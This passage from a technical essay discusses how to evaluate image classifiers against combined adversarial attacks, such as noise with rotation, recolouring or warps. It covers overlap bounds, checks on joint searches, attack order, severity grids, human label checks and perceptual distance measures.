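The noise-trained network has the smallest gap and the lowest composed score. Rotation and translation alone made it misclassify most images, and with a union score of 11.2%, its gap could not exceed 11.2 points. The combination caused errors on 60% of the images that survived the union test, nearly the same share as for the union-trained network. A report should therefore give the union score alongside the gap in points.

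Switching from PGD to the stronger adaptive attack lowers most scores but hardly changes the gaps, which become 35.6, 13.8, 19.2 and 7.0 points.

The bound also works on papers that ran no union test. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) describes ReColorAdv, an attack that recolours a whole picture with one function, so all pixels of the same colour change in the same way. The program stores the function as a grid of 16 × 32 × 32 reference colours and interpolates between them. Gradient steps adjust the new value of each reference colour, which can differ from the original by at most 0.06 in each of three colour coordinates scaled from 0 to 1. A penalty favours changes that move similar colours in similar directions.

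Laidlaw and Feizi combined recolouring with l_∞ noise of 8/255 and tuned both together. A CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES was 84.4% accurate on clean images, 59.2% under recolouring, 53.6% under noise and 22.0% under both. The overlap bound, which is the lowest accuracy possible if every image that fails under the combination also fails under recolouring or noise alone, is 28.4%. At least 6.4% of the images therefore failed only under the combination.

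That result is evidence of a gap only if the separate attacks together missed less than 6.4 points of errors. The noise score is probably close to the true value, because the similar TRADES network that Rowe and colleagues tested scored 53.0% under the adaptive attack. The recolouring score has no comparable check. For Rowe and colleagues' union-trained network, the separate attacks would have had to miss 27 points of errors to erase the gap, which is much less plausible.

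A composed score above the overlap bound does not show whether the union score is higher than the composed score. In *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019) tested a noise-trained CIFAR-10 network against noise combined with rotations of up to 7.5 degrees and translations of up to 3.2 pixels. Its accuracy was 81.3% on clean images, 58.9% under the shifts, 38.1% under noise and 18.7% under both. They write that the strengths of the attacks "seem to stack", and the accuracy losses do nearly add up. But the overlap bound is 15.8%, so the union score could be anywhere from there to 38.1%, and the gap between it and the composed score could be zero or as large as 19.4 points.

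Recording the result for each image removes the uncertainty and takes almost no extra work. Engstrom and colleagues did this for rotation and translation, and charted how many images they could get the classifier to mislabel with either change alone and how many required both. Counting images the same way for noise and a shift gives the union-composition gap directly.

### Checking the joint attack against its parts

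An attacker can leave out either the shift or the noise, so a good joint attack should make the classifier misclassify every image that either one alone causes it to misclassify. The tester can check this using only the results they already have.

The joint attack of Gao and colleagues fails the check badly on several networks, and smaller failures are common elsewhere. One of Laidlaw and Feizi's networks was 2.7% accurate under small warps alone but 4.6% accurate under warps, recolouring and noise together. A network tested by Jordan and colleagues was 0.49% accurate under noise alone and 0.69% accurate when the attack could also rotate and translate the image. These differences don't affect either paper's conclusions, but they show that a search with more settings can find a weaker attack.

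Total accuracies can hide such failures. Suppose noise alone breaks 40 of 100 images, and the joint attack breaks 50. Those 50 may include only 30 of the original 40. The joint attack has then missed a quarter of the images that it should have broken with no shift, and probably some of the harder joint failures too. The tester should count these misses image by image.

An easy repair is to count an image as an error if any of the attacks makes the classifier mislabel it. This makes the composed score more accurate, but it also guarantees that the score passes the check, even if the joint search was poor. Testers should also publish the unrepaired score.

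The separate attacks need as much care, because a weak noise attack makes the union score too high and exaggerates the gap. Maini and colleagues note that Tramèr and Boneh mention no restarts for their CIFAR-10 attacks, so further restarts might have lowered the accuracies. They recommend several restarts and a broad set of attacks. AutoAttack is a sensible minimum for the noise, on both the original and the shifted images. Croce and colleagues also invite attacks designed for a particular defence, especially where AutoAttack outputs a warning that its score may be too high.

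A joint search that runs PGD at 300 rotations and translations gets 300 chances to find harmful noise. If the noise-only attack runs PGD once, part of the gap between the two attacks' results may come from the extra attempts. Running PGD from 300 random starts on the unshifted image would show how large that part is.

Even a careful comparison of attacks can't prove that a gap exists, because both scores are upper bounds on true robust accuracy. A proof needs a certified lower bound on the union score that is higher than the joint score under attack. The CIFAR-10 results for transformation-specific smoothing don't meet this condition, because its certified accuracy under rotation and brightness changes is 61.4%, which is lower than its 64.0% accuracy under the attack that also adds noise.

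### How to search, and in what order

The number of settings is a reasonable guide to the search method. A grid or random sampling suits rotation and translation, which have few settings. Gradient steps suit warps, which have many, and ReColorAdv, which has thousands. Laidlaw and Feizi ran 300 steps per image and kept the best result from any step, a simple precaution that the smile attack lacked.

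If a shift has few settings, the noise attack should run at every grid point. Running 20 steps of PGD at each of the 300 grid points that Rowe and colleagues used takes 6,000 gradient steps per image, or 60 million for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

The tester can avoid most of that computation by running the faster two-stage search first and setting aside the images it causes the network to misclassify. For the union-trained network, about 2,040 images would remain, and the full search on those would take about 12 million steps. The full search could still find many more errors, which would lower the composed score from 20.4%.

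Jordan and colleagues found that the order of operations made little difference to their attacks, whereas Tsai and colleagues found that attacks were stronger when noise was added last. The search method may explain the disagreement. Jordan and colleagues tuned all the changes together, so their search could adjust the noise to suit a later rotation, while Tsai and colleagues tuned each operation and then left it fixed.

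Testers should add the adversarial noise after the attribute shift unless the threat suggests another order. This order matches an attacker who edits a finished photograph. It also keeps the noise within its stated budget, because a contrast change applied after the noise can enlarge it. A pattern printed on a physical object calls for the reverse order, because tilt and lighting alter its appearance after it is printed. A tester who uses the reverse order, or lets the attacker choose the order, should limit the difference between the final image and the same shifted image without noise.

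### Several strengths of shift

Testing at a single strength can lead to choosing the wrong model. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) added ten levels of Gaussian noise to MNIST digits and trained networks on only the clean digits and the mildest level. They compared ordinary training with more than 20 methods meant to help with unfamiliar data. The table shows some of the results, each an average over the three best of 20 networks at level 4. The noise's standard deviation is 0.32 at level 4, 0.40 at level 5 and 0.48 at level 6, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

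| Network | Training method | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | CAD | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% |
| Small network | Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Spectral decoupling | 97.8% | 92.4% | 76.5% |

On the small network, CAD is slightly ahead of Mixup at level 4 but almost 11 points behind at level 6. The two ResNet-50 methods are within half a point of each other at level 4 and about 22 points apart at level 6, although the level 6 results for ordinary training have a spread of 14.6 points. Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 images that they darkened and made grainy to imitate low light.

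These experiments included no adversarial attacks, so they are only indirect evidence about joint tests. However, the results of Rowe and colleagues support the same conclusion, because their union-trained network and TRADES-All score nearly the same under noise alone but very differently in the composed test. A test limited to 10 degrees would presumably give an intermediate result, but nobody has published the curve.

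A better design varies the limits on both rotation and noise. For example, rotation limits of 0, 10, 20 and 30 degrees and noise budgets of 0, 2, 4 and 8 steps out of 255 make 16 combinations. The combinations with no noise give accuracy under rotation alone, those with no rotation give accuracy under noise alone, and the one with neither gives clean accuracy. Jordan and colleagues did something similar with noise and small warps. A grid search out to 30 degrees already includes the smaller angles, so the smaller limits need no further attacks.

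The curves also provide a check on the search. When the attacker picks the worst setting, widening the limits cannot raise true accuracy, so if the measured curve rises anywhere, the search has missed errors. This check doesn't apply when every image has the same fixed severity, since a network may do better at 20 degrees than at 10.

Averages over severities, such as the combined score in OODRobustBench, don't show how a model's performance changes with severity. A model that does well in light fog but fails in thick fog can have the same average as one that is mediocre in both.

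### Checking labels with people

All of these scores assume that the correct label stays the same, which may be true for each change alone but not for the combination. A person might recognise a lemon after a mild colour change, or in a dim, noisy picture, but not with all three changes together.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, showed 184 people a total of 1,707 digits in which an attack had altered some of the pixels. People classified 90% of the digits correctly when the attack had altered no more than 14.29% of the pixels, only slightly worse than for unaltered digits. Above that level, their accuracy dropped to 71%. A tester who expected 100% accuracy on these more heavily altered digits would call a classifier fragile even if it did as well as people.

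A joint test could set its limits the same way, by raising the shift and the noise together until people make more mistakes than they do on the original images. Participants should choose from the full list of classes, because a question such as "Is this still a dog?" reveals the expected answer.

The tester should also show people the images on which the attack succeeded, because a random sample of shifted images can be misleading. A worst-case search selects images that are ambiguous to the classifier, and some of those will be ambiguous to people too. If people judge that the label has changed in 10% of 200 such images, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. Showing them each image with the shift but no noise as well would reveal whether the shift or the noise changed the label.

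Label errors can create a false gap. If 5% of test images become unrecognisable only when both changes are present, the classifier may fail on all of them, which would add 5 points to the union-composition gap. Those 5 points would be a small part of the union-trained network's 33-point gap, but they could account for most of the 6.4-point minimum in the recolouring test.

### Whether a joint attack wins only because it has more options

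Joint attacks could do more damage simply because their rules permit more. Their rules do permit more than those of either attack alone, and Laidlaw and Feizi prove a version of this. For example, if two grey pixels both have the value 0.8, an attacker may be allowed to darken the whole picture by up to 10% and then change each pixel by up to 0.03. Darkening can take both pixels to 0.72, and noise can then raise the first to 0.75. Noise alone can't produce this result because the second pixel has moved by 0.08, and darkening alone can't because it keeps equal pixels equal. Jordan and colleagues prove a similar result for noise and small warps.

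A composed score below a union score is not a finding by itself. The size of the gap matters, and so does whether a larger amount of one change alone would have done the same damage without being more noticeable. Tramèr and Boneh partly addressed this problem by splitting the budget between the two changes, and the mixed attack still did clearly more damage than the union. But splitting the budget assumes that half a rotation plus half the noise is no more noticeable than the full amount of either, which they did not measure.

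Jordan and colleagues measured how visible the changes were, using two standard scores for the difference between pictures. LPIPS feeds both pictures to an image-recognition network and compares the network's internal responses. SSIM, an older measure, compares the pictures' local structure. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network that had been trained on noise and small warps together, and they varied the attack's limit on each. A warp limit of 1.6 means that each pixel may take its colour from up to 1.6 pixels away. The table gives LPIPS distances multiplied by 1,000, and lower values mean a less visible change.

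| Noise limit | Warp limit (pixels) | Accuracy | LPIPS distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0 | 36.1% | 2.83 |
| 0 | 1.6 | 24.3% | 5.00 |
| 4/255 | 0.8 | 28.2% | 2.67 |
| 8/255 | 0.4 | 22.8% | 2.63 |
| 8/255 | 1.6 | 9.7% | 4.13 |

Adding a slight warp to the full noise lowered accuracy from 36.1% to 22.8%, while the average distance fell a little. The warp therefore did not make the change more visible by that measure, or by SSIM. With both limits at their maximum, accuracy fell to 9.7%, but the distance rose well above that of noise alone, so the sceptic's objection is reasonable for that attack.

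Adding a warp to the noise can make the attacked picture look closer to the original. This is probably because the attack's loss stops improving once the classifier makes an error, and a warp helps the attack reach that point before it has used the whole noise budget.

In another experiment, Jordan and colleagues removed the limits and searched for the smallest LPIPS distance that would fool a noise-trained network. Both the noise-only attack and the attack combining noise with warps succeeded on every image. The average distance was 0.231 with noise alone and 0.158 with noise and warps, about a third less. Unlimited noise can already turn any picture into any other, so the warps added no new images. They helped because the search found nearby errors more easily when it could move pixels as well as recolour them. This is an advantage for an attacker, but a better search over noise alone might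 close the gap.

Laidlaw and Feizi found much the same with ReColorAdv. When they varied the limits on recolouring and noise, combining the two caused many more errors with little increase, and sometimes a decrease, in LPIPS distance. For a given error rate, the least visible attack used both recolouring and noise.

These distances are only proxies for human judgement. Neither group asked people whether they could see the changes, so we don't know whether the difference between 2.83 and 2.63 is noticeable. LPIPS also depends on a neural network, so an attack that minimises it may find changes that the network misses but people would see. That is less likely in the experiment without limits, because the SSIM distance fell by about a third as well, although the attack was not minimising it.

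The comparisons also cover only small warps and colour changes. LPIPS compares pictures position by position, so it would probably rate a 30-degree rotation as a large change, even though a person sees the same object at a different angle. For rotation, it is more useful to compare the rotated picture with and without noise. Rowe and colleagues print such pairs and describe them as indistinguishable to people, but they report no test with viewers. If the camera caused the tilt, this is also the only comparison that matters for detecting an attacker, because the attacker added only the noise.
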